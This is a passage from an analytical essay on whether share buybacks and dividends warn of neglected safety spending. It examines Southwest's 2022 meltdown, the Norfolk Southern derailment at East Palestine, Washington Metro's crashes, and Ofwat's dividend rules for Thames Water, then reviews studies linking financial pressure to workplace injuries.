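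The storm separated crews from their aircraft, and by the time Southwest's software had worked out how to reassign them, more cancellations had made the plan useless. Crew members had to phone in their locations, often waiting for hours, while schedulers matched them to flights by hand. The pilots' union had complained about this technology for years, and in November 2022 one of its leaders warned that a single thunderstorm or router failure could bring the whole operation down. The public had also seen a smaller breakdown in October 2021, when Southwest cancelled more than 2,000 flights over a few days.

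The collapse cost Southwest about $800 million before tax in the last quarter of 2022. In its *Consent Order* (2025), the U.S. Department of Transportation accepted evidence that the airline had since put more than $1 billion into its operations, including $112.4 million in the centre that manages its network. The $112.4 million is about 1% of what the airline had earlier spent on buybacks. Among the ten largest airlines, Southwest rose from sixth to third in on-time performance and from eighth to third in the share of flights completed. The department attributed this to the investment and waived the last $11 million of Southwest's fine.

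Given these figures, Southwest could probably have bought a more resilient system earlier, but neither order addresses whether buybacks were the reason it didn't. The department fined the airline for poor customer service, late refunds and missing flight notifications. It closed a separate investigation into unrealistic schedules without a finding. Pete Buttigieg, the transport secretary, said the penalty was a signal to the industry against "cutting corners", according to WPR's *Southwest will pay a $140 million fine for its meltdown*.

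The timing of Southwest's payouts would also have made them a poor signal. The airline stopped buying back shares in March 2020, and the terms of its pandemic aid then barred buybacks and dividends until the end of September 2022. On 7 December, two weeks before the collapse, it announced that it would resume its dividend. Outsiders would have seen no payouts for most of the preceding three years, as the software aged.

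Federal rules help explain why the damage took the form of cancellations. They limit how long crews can work and require a qualified crew on every flight, so an airline that doesn't know where its pilots are has to ground its aircraft. No comparable rule required Southwest to have scheduling software that could recover from a large storm, so its managers could postpone a computer upgrade much more easily than a required inspection. One would expect a company under pressure to save to move money away from areas regulators ignore, but this one case can't establish that companies generally do.

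### Norfolk Southern before East Palestine

On 3 February 2023, 38 cars of a Norfolk Southern freight train derailed at East Palestine, Ohio. Some were carrying hazardous chemicals, and a fire broke out. Three days later, officials had vinyl chloride released from five tank cars and burned, which sent a black cloud over the town. Nobody was killed, but up to 2,000 residents had to leave their homes.

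The company had been paying out far more than its free cash flow. The figures below are rounded and come from its annual reports.

| Year | Cash from operations ($ billion) | Capital spending ($ billion) | Buybacks ($ billion) | Dividends ($ billion) | Payout ratio | Average number of employees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 3.7 | 2.0 | 2.8 | 0.8 | About 200% | 26,700 |
| 2019 | 3.9 | 2.0 | 2.1 | 0.9 | About 160% | 24,600 |
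| 2020 | 3.6 | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.0 | About 110% | 20,200 |
| 2021 | 4.3 | 1.5 | 3.4 | 1.0 | About 160% | 18,500 |
| 2022 | 4.2 | 1.9 | 3.1 | 1.2 | About 190% | 18,900 |

Over five years Norfolk Southern paid its shareholders nearly $18 billion, about $7 billion more than its free cash flow, and covered most of the gap by borrowing. Its workforce shrank by almost 30% over the same period, while traffic fell by much less. In March 2022 the board approved another $10 billion of buybacks.

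Martin Oberman, who chaired the Surface Transportation Board, which regulates railroads' prices and service, had been criticising this pattern before the derailment. In a 2021 speech he said the largest railroads had paid out $191 billion in buybacks and dividends since 2010 and invested $138 billion in their networks. The following spring he complained that they had cut 45,000 jobs, or 29% of their workforce, in six years, and he blamed the cuts for late and cancelled trains. His argument at the time was about service to customers, as safety was the responsibility of the Federal Railroad Administration.

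After East Palestine, politicians applied the argument to safety. At a Senate hearing in March 2023, Sherrod Brown, a senator from Ohio, said Norfolk Southern had cut more than a third of its jobs in a decade while it spent billions on buybacks. He said the accident might have been prevented or less severe if the company had focused more on safety and less on profit. Another senator, Jeff Merkley, asked the chief executive, Alan Shaw, to stop buybacks until the company had completed a set of safety measures. Shaw promised only to keep investing in safety.

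### What the investigators found

The NTSB traced the derailment to one overheated wheel bearing on the 23rd car. The bearing on the hopper car failed, the axle separated and the cars behind came off the track, according to Trains' *NTSB releases final East Palestine report*. The Federal Railroad Administration also traced the derailment to the bearing, Worrell reports in *FRA Issues Final Accident Report on NS Derailment*.

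The train passed three trackside detectors designed to catch hot bearings. The first measured the bearing at 38°F above the air temperature. Eleven miles on, at Salem, the second measured 103°F above, although the bearing was already on fire, according to Salem News' *NTSB draft report concludes hot wheel bearing caused derailment, vent-and-burn unnecessary* (2024). Norfolk Southern told crews to stop and inspect a bearing only at 170°F, so the Salem reading sent a low-priority alert to a remote desk and nothing to the train. The third detector, almost 20 miles on in East Palestine, measured 253°F and alerted the crew. They started braking, but the axle was about to fail, according to Progressive Railroading's *Insights, fallout from NTSB's final report on East Palestine derailment*.

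Norfolk Southern decided how far apart to place its bearing detectors and what temperature would trigger an alarm. Roll Call's *NTSB says bad sensor, poor response worsened East Palestine wreck* (2024) explains that federal rules neither require the detectors nor govern their use, although failed bearings are the most common mechanical cause of train accidents. The NTSB recommended federal standards. If a jet engine had a fault this common and dangerous, the FAA could issue a directive making further flights illegal. Without such rules, Norfolk Southern itself weighed the cost of more detectors and more false alarms against a risk that fell partly on people living beside the track.

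After the derailment, Norfolk Southern planned to add about 200 detectors. If each cost as much as $500,000, the total would be $100 million, or about 3% of what the company spent on buybacks in 2022. So the company had the money, as Boeing did. But in its finding on the cause, the NTSB cited the bearing and the detectors and did not mention buybacks or job cuts. The NTSB's *Failed Wheel Bearing Caused Norfolk Southern Train Derailment in East Palestine, Ohio* lists other problems, such as poorly trained volunteer firefighters and an old type of tank car that was still in use for hazardous goods. The agency also found that burning the vinyl chloride was unnecessary and that Norfolk Southern and its contractors had given the local commander misleading information.

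Staff cuts could have contributed in ways that a finding on cause does not cover. A railroad with fewer car inspectors and fewer people watching alerts is more likely to miss problems. But the bearing sits inside a closed housing, where an inspector walking past the train can rarely see wear, and the train had three people on board, one of them a trainee. Supporting Brown's argument would require evidence that someone wanted detectors placed closer together, a lower alarm temperature or more people watching alerts, and that managers refused in order to save money. BP's files contained such evidence about Texas City. The investigators' account of East Palestine supports a narrower criticism, that the company made poor decisions about how cautious to be.

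Norfolk Southern would not have stood out by its payouts either. Union Pacific, a larger railroad, spent about $6.3 billion on buybacks in 2022, roughly twice as much as Norfolk Southern, and had also cut thousands of jobs, but it had no derailment like the one at East Palestine. Norfolk Southern's accident rate was a better indication of trouble, because it had risen in each of the four years before the derailment, and the company had presented the figures to its investors.

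### The Washington Metro before 2009

The Washington Metropolitan Area Transit Authority, known as Metro, gets its money from fares and from the governments of Washington, Maryland, Virginia and the United States. It cannot buy back shares or pay dividends. Until 2018 it had no tax revenue reserved for capital spending, so it had to negotiate with several governments each year.

On 22 June 2009 a train ran into the back of a stopped train near Fort Totten station, killing nine people, including the driver. Metro trains were under automatic control, and the circuit that should have detected the stopped train had failed. The signalling system therefore showed the track as clear to the approaching train. In its 2010 report the NTSB found that Metro's engineers had developed a better test for such circuits after two near-collisions in 2005, but Metro had not made sure that its maintenance staff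 used it.

That test would have cost very little, so a lack of money doesn't explain the missed fault well. Money had more to do with the number of deaths. The front car of the moving train, which crumpled over most of its length, belonged to one of Metro's oldest series, about a quarter of the fleet. After a crash in 2004, the NTSB had recommended that Metro retire these cars early or strengthen them. Metro replied that its tax-saving leases with investors committed it to keeping the cars until the end of 2014. Because the work had been publicly identified and Metro refused it for a financial reason, this is a clearer example of deferred safety spending than most of the items at Boeing, although the investors here were parties to a lease rather than shareholders.

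### The smoke accident and the emergency repairs

On 12 January 2015 a Metro train stopped near L'Enfant Plaza station in a tunnel that was filling with smoke. One passenger died and 91 people were injured. Electricity leaking from the cables that feed the power rail had caused a short circuit, which burned through the equipment. Metro had installed some of the cable connections in leaky tunnels without the sleeves that keep out water and dirt. The NTSB blamed Metro's ineffective inspection and maintenance, and its senior managers' failure to deal with foreseeable risks.

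In March 2016 another cable caught fire. Paul Wiedefeld, who had become general manager a few months earlier, shut the entire rail system for 29 hours so that crews could inspect about 600 cables. They found 26 that needed repair. Three were so badly damaged that Wiedefeld said he would have stopped the trains if he had known about them. Metro had checked its cables after the 2015 accident, so the public had reason to think the problem was fixed. That June Metro began SafeTrack, which fit about three years of track work into one by closing sections of line for days or weeks at a time.

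Metro's managers faced much the same pressure as the supervisors in Repenning and Sterman's factories. Trains ran for 135 of the 168 hours in a week, which left 33 for track work, and every extra hour of maintenance meant less service. Passengers and politicians notice when trains stop early but can't see a missing cable sleeve. Governments also funded expansion. The first part of a new line to the Virginia suburbs, which the region's airports authority built for about $2.9 billion, opened six months before the smoke accident.

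In some years before 2016, Metro spent only about two-thirds of its capital budget, partly because crews could not get onto the tracks. An outsider looking for cash leaving the system would have found none, and would have overestimated the work being done if they had relied on the size of the budget.

### What the public could read about the backlog

Anyone interested could have learned about Metro's maintenance backlog, because public bodies kept publishing estimates of it.

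| Year | Source | What it disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 | A regional panel on Metro's funding | A shortfall of about $2.4 billion over ten years |
| 2006 | NTSB recommendation | The oldest cars protected passengers poorly in a crash |
| 2008 | Metro's own estimate of its capital needs | About $11 billion needed over ten years |
| 2010 | NTSB report on the Fort Totten collision | Poor maintenance of signals and a weak safety culture |
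| 2015 | Federal Transit Administration inspection | Too little time on the tracks for maintenance |
| 2016 | Metro's updated estimate | About $25 billion needed over ten years, roughly $7 billion of it for overdue work |

The first three were available before the 2009 collision, so the warning was early and public, but it was vague. The estimates covered buses, escalators and station roofs as well as signals, and a reader couldn't tell how much of the total would prevent an accident. Other old transit systems had backlogs too, so a long list of overdue repairs would not by itself have set Washington apart. In 2010 the Federal Transit Administration put the national total at nearly $78 billion.

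The NTSB's 2006 recommendation was much more specific. It identified a type of car, a danger and a remedy, and Metro's refusal was on record. It also identified a reason people would die in a collision, though no one could have used it to predict when one would happen.

### Sorting the cases

The table below counts an accident as serious if it killed several people, injured dozens or forced a town to evacuate. That standard excludes Southwest flight 1380, which had one death, and Boeing's door plug blowout. A stricter reader could move Southwest into the first column. PG&E is in the upper row because it paid a steady dividend, although its payouts were ordinary for a large company. BP is in that row for 2005, and also for 2010 because its 2009 dividend exceeded its free cash flow.

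US airlines also provide the case with no payouts and no serious accident. The terms of their pandemic aid barred payouts from the spring of 2020, and the airlines had no fatal accidents on scheduled flights in 2020 or 2021. But they also flew much less, with flight hours down 55% in 2020, according to the NTSB's *U.S. Civil Aviation Fatalities and Flight Activity Decreased in 2020* (2021).

The number of names in each box says nothing about probability, because the upper right leaves out hundreds of false positives.

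| | Serious accident | No serious accident |
|---|---|---|
| **High or steady payouts** | Boeing (2018 and 2019 crashes); PG&E (2010 explosion and 2017 fires); BP (2005 and 2010); Norfolk Southern (2023) | US airlines (2010 to 2019); ExxonMobil (mid-2000s) |
| **No payouts** | Washington Metro (2009 and 2015); PG&E (2018 Camp Fire) | US airlines (mid-2020 to 2021) |

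## Thames Water: a regulator that limits dividends when performance is poor

Apart from PG&E, which a judge barred from paying dividends during its probation, none of these companies had to show that it was maintaining its equipment before it paid shareholders. The large water companies of England and Wales have faced a similar requirement since May 2023. Ofwat, which regulates their prices and service, can penalise a company for paying a dividend that its performance does not justify. It first used this power against Thames Water, the largest of the water companies.

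Thames Water has 10.7 million water customers and 16.4 million sewerage customers in London and the Thames Valley. Like PG&E, it is a monopoly that earns a return on its past investment, which Ofwat calls the regulatory capital value.

### Debt, dividends and old pipes

The government privatised the water industry in 1989 and wrote off its debts. The German utility RWE bought Thames Water in 2001 and sold it five years later for £8 billion to Kemble Water, a consortium led by the Australian bank Macquarie. According to the Wikipedia article *Thames Water*, the owners took substantial dividends during Macquarie's 11 years of ownership, while debt rose from £4.14 billion to £10.5 billion in 2017 prices. Some of that borrowing paid for construction. In 2007 the company announced £1 billion of capital spending in a single year, then a record for a British water company.

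The debt kept growing after Macquarie left in 2017. The table combines figures from Thames Water's *Annual Performance Report 2026* (2026) and the company's results for the previous year. The last pollution figure is the company's 2024 count reduced by 18%, the fall it reported.

| Year to March | Dividends (£ million) | Net debt (£ billion) | Net debt as a share of regulatory capital value | Pollution incidents (calendar year) |
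|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 196 | 16.2 | 81% | 350 (2023) |
| 2025 | 0 | 17.7 | 84% | 470 (2024) |
| 2026 | 0 | 19.6 | 86% | About 385 (2025) |

About 40% of Thames Water's assets are more than 100 years old. Its network leaked 573.7 million litres a day in 2025-26, equal to more than a fifth of the water it supplies. Leakage was a known problem long before the dividend rules. In a case it closed in 2018, Ofwat found that Thames Water had broken its legal obligations on leaks. The company also paid an automatic penalty of £8.55 million for missing its 2016-17 target.

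Thames Water's sewage record is also poor. Storm overflows are supposed to release untreated sewage only in heavy rain, but Ofwat's findings suggested that three-quarters of the company's overflows were spilling routinely, according to the BBC's *Thames Water fined £122.7m in biggest ever penalty*.

Thames Water is late with some of the work that would reduce pollution. It promised 812 environmental schemes for 2020 to 2025, then told its regulators that it would probably miss the deadline on more than 100 of them, as Ofwat (2025) reported when it opened an investigation. Because untreated sewage is a danger to swimmers, delaying this work defers safety spending. The company also lists 229 sewage works that still need attention, and estimates the cost at roughly £1.8 billion. Its 2023-24 dividends would have covered about a tenth of that. The company blames limits on what it can charge customers,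 and says its bills do not fully fund the work.

### What a board must consider

Ofwat already required companies to have a dividend policy, but in 2022 it judged that nine of the 17 whose prices it controlled fell short of its expectations. It tightened the rules in Ofwat's *Decision under sections 13 and 12A of the Water Industry Act 1991* (2023), which changed every large company's licence from 17 May 2023. A board that wants to pay a dividend must now go through these steps:

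1. It approves a written dividend policy and pays only in accordance with it.
2. It makes sure that the payment will not weaken the company's ability to finance its business, allowing for present and future investment needs and long-term financial resilience.
3. It takes account of the company's service to customers and the environment over time, including its performance levels.
4. It checks that the payment rewards efficiency and good management of risk.
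5. It explains in the annual performance report how performance affected the decision, as Ofwat's *Expectations for monopoly company annual performance reporting 2023-24* (2024) requires.

The rule has no numerical threshold for poor performance. Ofwat judges performance "in the round and over time" and does not expect a company to meet every target before paying a dividend. It relies mainly on performance commitments, which are published targets for things like leaks, burst mains and pollution. Thames Water met 11 of its 20 common targets in 2025-26, up from five of 13 the year before. It missed the targets for leakage, pollution and supply interruptions, but met those for burst mains, sewer collapses and storm overflows.

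Boards still decide whether to pay dividends, and Ofwat can penalise them afterwards. Only a separate rule, the cash lock-up, blocks payments in advance. It depends on credit ratings, which are rating agencies' grades of a company's ability to repay its debts. Since 1 April 2025 the lock-up has applied as soon as a rating falls to BBB-, the lowest grade in the range that lenders regard as reasonably safe ("investment grade"). It also applies if a rating one step higher carries a warning of a possible downgrade for three months, unless Ofwat agrees otherwise. During a lock-up the company needs Ofwat's approval to transfer or lend money to other companies in its group, with limited exceptions.

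A company with a strong credit rating could therefore pay a dividend despite polluting rivers, though it would risk a penalty, while a company with a weak rating would need the regulator's permission even if its rivers were clean.

Of the 38 organisations and individuals who gave Ofwat their views on the change to dividend policies, 18 supported it and 19 opposed it. Opponents said that investors might see it as Ofwat taking control of dividends and demand a higher return, which would raise bills. Ofwat replied that boards would remain responsible and that well-run companies could still pay reasonable dividends. Thames Water's later trouble raising money does not clearly show that the opponents were right, because its debts and its dispute over prices would have worried investors anyway.

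### Two dividends and a penalty

Thames Water paid £37.5 million to its immediate parent company in October 2023 and another £158.3 million in March 2024. The company says none of this was a return to the group's outside investors, which are mostly pension funds and sovereign wealth funds. Part went towards interest on the holding companies' own debts and part to pension schemes. The largest part settled debts that other group companies owed Thames Water for tax losses.

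The company's claim about its outside investors may well be true, but the money or its value still left the business that maintains the pipes, and some of it went to Kemble's lenders instead of Kemble's shareholders. A better argument for Thames Water is that its shareholders had put in £500 million of new equity in March 2023, more than twice the dividends of the following year. They had also agreed to provide another £750 million on certain conditions, but withheld it in March 2024, the month of the second dividend, after deciding that Ofwat's terms did not meet those conditions.

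Thames Water also told Ofwat that it needed the payments to keep its access to debt markets, according to ITV News' *Thames Water fined for 'unjustified' dividend payments to shareholders* (2024). Ofwat called the result "the extraction of value". The holding companies defaulted on their debts anyway in April 2024. A rating agency downgraded Thames Water the same month, which put it in lock-up. The timing somewhat supports the company's fear that trouble at the parent would spread, but the dividends had delayed the default by a few months at most.

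Ofwat (2024) provisionally found both payments in breach. It accepted £27.1 million of the March dividend, which funded pensions, but said that the board had failed to consider how the other £131.3 million would affect the company. The final decisions came on 28 May 2025:

| Breach | Penalty (£ million) | Share of relevant turnover |
|---|---|---|
| Sewage treatment and storm overflows | 104.5 | 9% |
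| Dividends | 18.2 | 0.75% |
| Total | 122.7 | |

The larger penalty, a record for Ofwat, came with an order to produce plans for repairing the sewage system. Ofwat reduced the smaller penalty, for the dividends, from 1% of turnover because it had never enforced the dividend rule before, according to The Water Report's *Thames spared enforcement but is hit with £18m fine for dividend payments* (2024). The reduced penalty was about 11% of the £168.8 million in dividends that Ofwat considered unjustified. That would be a weak deterrent by itself, but Ofwat also said it would adjust the company's future prices to recover the value of the lost tax benefits. Thames Water maintained that it had considered its legal and regulatory obligations before declaring the dividends.

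### The company and Ofwat in late 2026

Thames Water was due to pay both penalties by 20 August 2025. Ofwat instead agreed to a payment plan, according to *Letter from Lord Katz to Baroness Blower* (Katz, 2025), a government minister's reply to a question in Parliament. The company paid 20% of each penalty that September, leaving about £98 million outstanding. It has remained in lock-up and paid no dividend in the past two financial years.

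By November 2026, Thames Water's debts exceeded £20 billion. Its lenders had just promised another £2.4 billion to keep it running until autumn 2027, and it was asking them to delay repayments by a year, to March 2028. The court hearing on that delay is set for 13 January 2027 (Wraight, 2026, *Thames Water signs support deal with creditors holding over £12bn*).

The creditors' latest offer to take over Thames Water includes £3.5 billion of equity and would write off £6.4 billion of debt, according to Reuters' *Thames Water’s creditors offer $4.58 billion in equity in rescue bid* (2026). They would take no dividends during a turnaround of nearly a decade and would set aside £1.47 billion to fix problems, according to LBC's *Thames Water creditors submit final £10bn rescue plan to get Government backing*. In return, they want Ofwat to temporarily waive some performance penalties. The company's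 board supports the offer, but in September a parliamentary committee called on the government to drop the takeover. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, plans laws that would allow public ownership of failing water companies.

Ofwat was still reviewing the offer in early December. The government said in July 2025 that it would abolish Ofwat and create a single water regulator.

### Where the rule depends on measurement

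Ofwat could call the dividends undeserved because it had years of published figures on leaks and spills. An official trying to apply the same rule to Norfolk Southern's trackside detectors or PG&E's hazardous trees would have had far less evidence.

Even with good data, a company's rating depends on how the regulator scores its performance. Ofwat classed Thames Water as "lagging" in 2024-25. Thames Water responds that it ranked best on sewer collapses and third best on leakage among the 11 companies that handle both water and sewage, though it missed its leakage target. Its pollution penalty then rose from £22 million to £64 million in a year when incidents fell, because Ofwat had raised the rates and added a separate measure for serious pollution.

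Most of the targets also measure failures that have already happened, and an old pipe can corrode for years before it bursts. The second step in the board's assessment, on future investment needs, is meant to cover this, but the board relies partly on its own estimate of them.

The case is weak evidence that payouts themselves warn of neglect. Water companies declared £1.4 billion of dividends in 2022-23, according to Ofwat's *The Monitoring Financial Resilience Report 2022-23* (2023), so a dividend would not have singled out Thames Water. Pollution incidents also did not fall as soon as the dividends stopped. They rose by 34% in 2024, which the company blamed on rain and high groundwater, and fell the following year as it increased investment. Ofwat ruled on whether the board had properly weighed the company's performance, and did not need to prove that the dividends had caused any leak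 or spill.

### Other ways to move money within a group

The performance test covers payments on ordinary and preference shares. Ofwat included preference shares because companies could otherwise have avoided the rule by issuing more of them. Money can still leave a regulated company in several other ways.

Thames Water has lent its immediate parent about £1.4 billion. Its results for the year to March 2025 include a £1,271 million loss on the loan, because it no longer expects repayment. That loss is more than six times the dividends of 2023-24. A loan that the parent never repays takes as much cash out of the business as a dividend of the same size, but the accounts show the loan as an asset until the lender recognises the loss. The company says customers will not pay for the loss. Lock-up restricts new loans of this kind, but outside lock-up such loans do not have to pass the performance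 test. Ofwat has also investigated Yorkshire Water's loans with an associated business.

**Fees.** A parent can charge its subsidiary for management or staff. If the owner of the invented pipeline company charged it £1 million a year for advice, the fee would reduce cash from operations just as the refused inspection would have, and an outsider could not tell the two apart. Thames Water's published fees are small, and it charges more than it pays. In 2025-26 it charged group companies about £2.4 million for services and paid one of them £0.1 million.

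A company that makes a tax loss can pass it to a profitable company in the same group, which then pays less tax. If the first company kept the loss, it could reduce its own tax bill in later years, and customers might benefit through lower prices. Thames Water's *Tax on ODI payments response to 2022-23 draft determination* (2023) says the company passed on about £506 million of losses that year but had received about £2,290 million from the group since 2005, and argues that customers would have gained nothing from the £506 million before 2030. This history is relevant to whether the group has treated Thames Water fairly overall, but Ofwat was judging a particular dividend.

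Thames Water's interest on external debt was £803 million in 2025-26, about four times the dividends it paid in the last year it paid any. Much of the borrowing paid for pipes and treatment works. But to the extent that earlier borrowing allowed the company to pay dividends, customers and lenders still bear the cost in years when it pays none.

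## What statistical studies say about payouts, financial pressure and injuries

Showing that payouts make accidents more likely would require comparing many companies, because a single case such as Thames Water cannot establish it. The closest research compares workplace injuries, which are common enough to analyze statistically, with companies' debts, cash and profit forecasts. It includes little on dividends and buybacks.

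### Companies short of cash

In *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, Cohn and Wardlaw (2016) matched injury records from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics to the accounts of the companies that owned the workplaces. Their data covered 2,251 companies and about 43,700 workplace-years (one workplace observed for one year) from 2002 to 2009. In an average year, about 4 in every 100 employees had a recorded injury, generally one that needed more than first aid.

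The main estimates compared each workplace with itself in other years, so a plant that is always dangerous could not distort the result. When a company's ratio of debt to assets rose by 22 percentage points, a typical difference between companies in the sample, its injury rate the next year was 5.6% higher. Debt in the previous two years predicted injuries but debt in later years did not, so the injuries probably did not cause the debt.

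The evidence on cash was weaker. Companies with more cash had fewer injuries, but this link disappeared when Cohn and Wardlaw compared each workplace with itself over time. They therefore looked for events that changed companies' cash for reasons unrelated to safety. The table shows the estimated change in injuries when yearly cash flow changes by about 15% of a company's assets.

| Event | Companies affected | Injuries | Main weakness |
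|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 tax holiday | Those with foreign profits, which they could bring home at 5.25% tax instead of 35% | Fell 8.7% | The size of each company's windfall is an assumption |
| Credit crisis of 2007 and 2008 | Those with a lot of debt falling due | Rose 11.9% | The comparison group had a different mix of industries and a different earlier trend |
| Oil price rises, 2002 to 2009 | Oil producers that also owned other kinds of workplace | Fell 8.4% at the other workplaces | Only 150 workplaces, owned by 19 companies |

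Each result could have another explanation, but it is hard to think of one that would fit all three.

*Do Corporate Taxes Affect Workplace Safety?* (2018), a working paper, compares workplaces in US states that changed their corporate tax rates with workplaces in states that did not. Injuries rose by 6% in the year after a tax increase, or by 9.4% in a comparison limited to neighbouring counties across state borders. There was no corresponding fall after tax cuts. This suggests that companies cut safety when they have less money but do not restore it when they have more, which conflicts with the result for the 2004 tax holiday.

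The tax effect also seems suspiciously large. The average tax increase was 0.8 percentage points, so it took less than 1% of the profit a company earned in that state. Cohn and Wardlaw estimate that a company would have to lose cash equal to about 15% of its assets for injuries to rise by a similar amount. The tax increases may have affected injuries in some way other than through lost cash, or the estimated tax effect may be too high.

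The main evidence on accidents, as opposed to injuries, comes from airlines. In 1990 the economist Nancy Rose found that airlines with higher operating margins (operating profit per dollar of revenue) were less likely to have serious accidents. Georges Dionne and colleagues found the same in 1997, along with some evidence that debt affected accidents at airlines whose debts exceeded their assets. Cohn and Wardlaw, who summarise both studies, point out that such work covers few companies in a single industry. Bad management could also cause both low profits and more accidents. Still, Rose's finding fits the good safety record of US airlines in the 2010s, when most of them could afford both maintenance and buybacks.

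Research on other harms mostly agrees. Cohn and Wardlaw cite working papers in which deaths in Chinese coal mines and product recalls increased with company debt. They also cite an older, small-sample study in which companies with more debt had fewer safety violations.

### Companies that just meet their forecasts

Stock analysts publish forecasts of companies' earnings per share (profit divided by the number of shares). *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (Judson Caskey and Bugra Ozel, CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2017) gives the example of eBay, whose share price fell 22% when it missed a forecast by one cent.

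Caskey and Ozel's *Earnings expectations and employee safety* (2017) compared companies that met the earnings forecast or beat it by no more than two cents with companies that missed it or beat it by more. It used injury records that the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, the federal workplace safety regulator, collected from 2002 to 2011. The sample had 868 companies and 35,350 workplace-years, according to their article *Workplace Injuries Are More Common When Companies Face Earnings Pressure* (2017).

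Injury rates were 5% to 15% higher at the companies that just met their forecasts. About 1 in 24 of their employees was injured in a year, compared with 1 in 27 at the other companies.

Caskey and Ozel think that managers who are close to missing a forecast make people work faster or longer and cut spending on training and upkeep. The evidence for both is indirect. The study used discretionary spending per employee as a proxy for safety spending, and injuries rose where it fell unusually low. Among companies that just met their forecasts, a 10% rise in output per employee went with about 1% more injuries than at other companies, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *Unearthing the Negative Consequences of Managing to Quarterly Earnings*.

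The study could not directly measure the pressure to meet forecasts, which is its main weakness. A company can come within two cents of its forecast without trying, and one that narrowly misses may have pushed its workers just as hard.

The link was weaker in heavily unionised industries, in states where injuries raise insurance costs more, and at companies that rely on government contracts, which they can lose over a poor safety record. In each case, someone outside head office makes injuries expensive for the company. The FAA's maintenance rules put the airlines in a similar position.

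Caskey and Ozel also suggest that investors could treat high injury rates as a warning that managers are straining to meet forecasts. Publishing the rates more prominently may reduce injuries. *Do Corporate Taxes Affect Workplace Safety?* cites research in which injuries at mines fell after owners had to put injury rates in their financial reports, even though the figures were already public.

Later studies have found similar patterns for other kinds of harm and pressure. UCLA Anderson Review describes two of them. In one, US companies released 15% more toxic substances when they barely met their forecasts. In the other, injuries were 10% higher at companies targeted by short sellers, who profit when a share price falls.

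A company that leaves the stock market no longer has quarterly forecasts to meet, so private-equity buyouts can be used to test whether injuries fall when that pressure stops. *Private Equity Buyouts and Workplace Safety* (Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw, 2020) followed 13,452 workplaces belonging to 244 listed companies that investors bought between 1997 and 2007, and compared them with workplaces of similar size in the same industries. From the four years before the buyout to the four years after, injuries per employee fell by 11% to 15% relative to the comparison group. Safety inspectors also found fewer violations, so the companies had probably not just stopped reporting injuries.

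Injuries fell more after buyouts at companies that many analysts had followed, which suggests that pressure to meet analysts' forecasts had contributed to them. The researchers call this conclusion speculative, and *Do Corporate Taxes Affect Workplace Safety?* cites a study in which companies with more analysts had fewer injuries. Buyers may also prefer companies whose operations are easy to improve. Executives whom the researchers interviewed attributed the fall to closer monitoring and a return to the core business.

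The buyouts also suggest that taking cash out of a company doesn't always harm safety. Buyouts typically pay departing shareholders largely with borrowed money, which the company has to repay. Injuries still fell on average, so better management seems to have outweighed the extra debt. They fell less after the more heavily indebted buyouts, which is consistent with the earlier results on debt.

### Buybacks made to reach a forecast

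A company can also use a buyback to reach its earnings forecast, and this is the only kind of buyback that Edmans conceded could lead to cuts. *The Real Effects of Share Repurchases* (Almeida, Fos and Kronlund, 2015) gives the example of a company with one billion shares that is about to report earnings of $2.99 a share against a forecast of $3.00. If it spends $600 million to buy back 10 million shares, it loses about $5 million in interest on that cash, but it divides its profit among 990 million shares and reports $3.01.

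The study covers 385,488 company-quarters from 1988 to 2010, excluding banks and regulated utilities. For each one, the researchers calculated what earnings per share would have been without any buyback. About 3.5% of companies that would have narrowly missed the forecast bought back enough shares to add at least a cent to earnings per share, compared with less than 1.5% of those that would have narrowly beaten it. Companies within a cent of the forecast should otherwise be much alike, so the researchers attribute later differences between the two groups to the buybacks.

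Over the next four quarters, the companies that bought shares to reach the forecast cut their capital spending by about 10% of the sample average. They also cut jobs by about 5% and research by about 3%. Their cash holdings fell, but their debt did not rise significantly.

The result applies only to buybacks made to reach a forecast. The study did not measure safety, and a 10% cut in capital spending could mean a cancelled warehouse as easily as a postponed pipe replacement. On average, the buybacks did not hurt the share price or later profitability, so shareholders would have had little reason to object.

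It is unclear how many buybacks are of this kind. Companies that would have narrowly missed their forecasts accounted for 37% of all the money spent on buybacks, but some of them would presumably have bought shares anyway. Guest, Kothari and Venkat studied US buybacks from 1988 to 2020 and found no widespread evidence that companies use them to manipulate the market, according to the Center On Executive Compensation's *Stock Buybacks on Trial*. Both findings can be true if only a minority of buybacks are harmful.

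Two other studies suggest that the cuts can last and can extend beyond companies with a forecast to meet. *How Do Short-Term Incentives Affect Long-Term Productivity?* (Almeida, Ersahin and colleagues, 2026) used census records of individual plants and found that incentives to make such buybacks lowered productivity, partly because companies invested less in better technology. *Do myopic firm owners trade off payouts for investment?* (Kroen, 2021) found that after the United States relaxed its rules on buybacks in 1982, companies with more short-term shareholders raised payouts by 1% of assets and reduced investment by the same amount. Neither study measured injuries.

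### Why high payouts can go with fewer injuries

Companies short of cash injure more workers, and companies with plenty of cash make the largest payouts. Across all companies, high payouts might therefore coincide with better safety, even if some companies were paying shareholders with money they should have spent on repairs.

Cohn and Wardlaw also included dividends in their analysis because companies that pay them usually have less trouble raising money. In their main estimate, a company whose dividends were higher by 2.5% of its assets, a typical difference, had about 2% fewer injuries. This result depends on how injuries are measured. For injuries that kept people off work, the difference was close to zero, and in two models that used the number of injuries instead of the rate, higher dividends went with slightly more injuries. The dividends and injuries also came from the same year,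 so the estimate cannot show whether dividends give advance warning. The study did not include buybacks.

Payouts are more worrying when the company is under financial pressure. The pressure may come from a forecast the company is about to miss, from a fall in cash while managers protect the dividend, as at PG&E and BP, or from borrowing to pay shareholders, as at Norfolk Southern. If the invented pipeline company has $50 million of assets and borrows $2 million to keep up its payouts in a bad year, its debt rises by 4% of its assets. Cohn and Wardlaw's estimate implies that this would lead to roughly 1% more injuries the following year, a change too small to detect at one company.

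Pressure to meet forecasts and shortages of cash also tend to affect different companies. Almeida and colleagues found little sign that companies with trouble raising money bought back shares to reach a forecast, presumably because they couldn't afford to. An outsider who watched only payouts would therefore miss many of the companies that Cohn and Wardlaw found to be more dangerous.

It is also unclear whether a buyback made under pressure is worse for workers than the alternatives. A manager who can meet the earnings forecast by spending $600 million of spare cash on buybacks has less need to lengthen shifts or cut training that quarter. The cuts in jobs and investment come over the following year, and it is not known whether injuries rise then.

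### The missing test

No published study found so far, including work from 2025 and 2026, directly tests for a link between total payouts and later injuries, product recalls, spills or accidents. Wang describes even the evidence on buybacks and investment as scant and says most studies look only at correlations.

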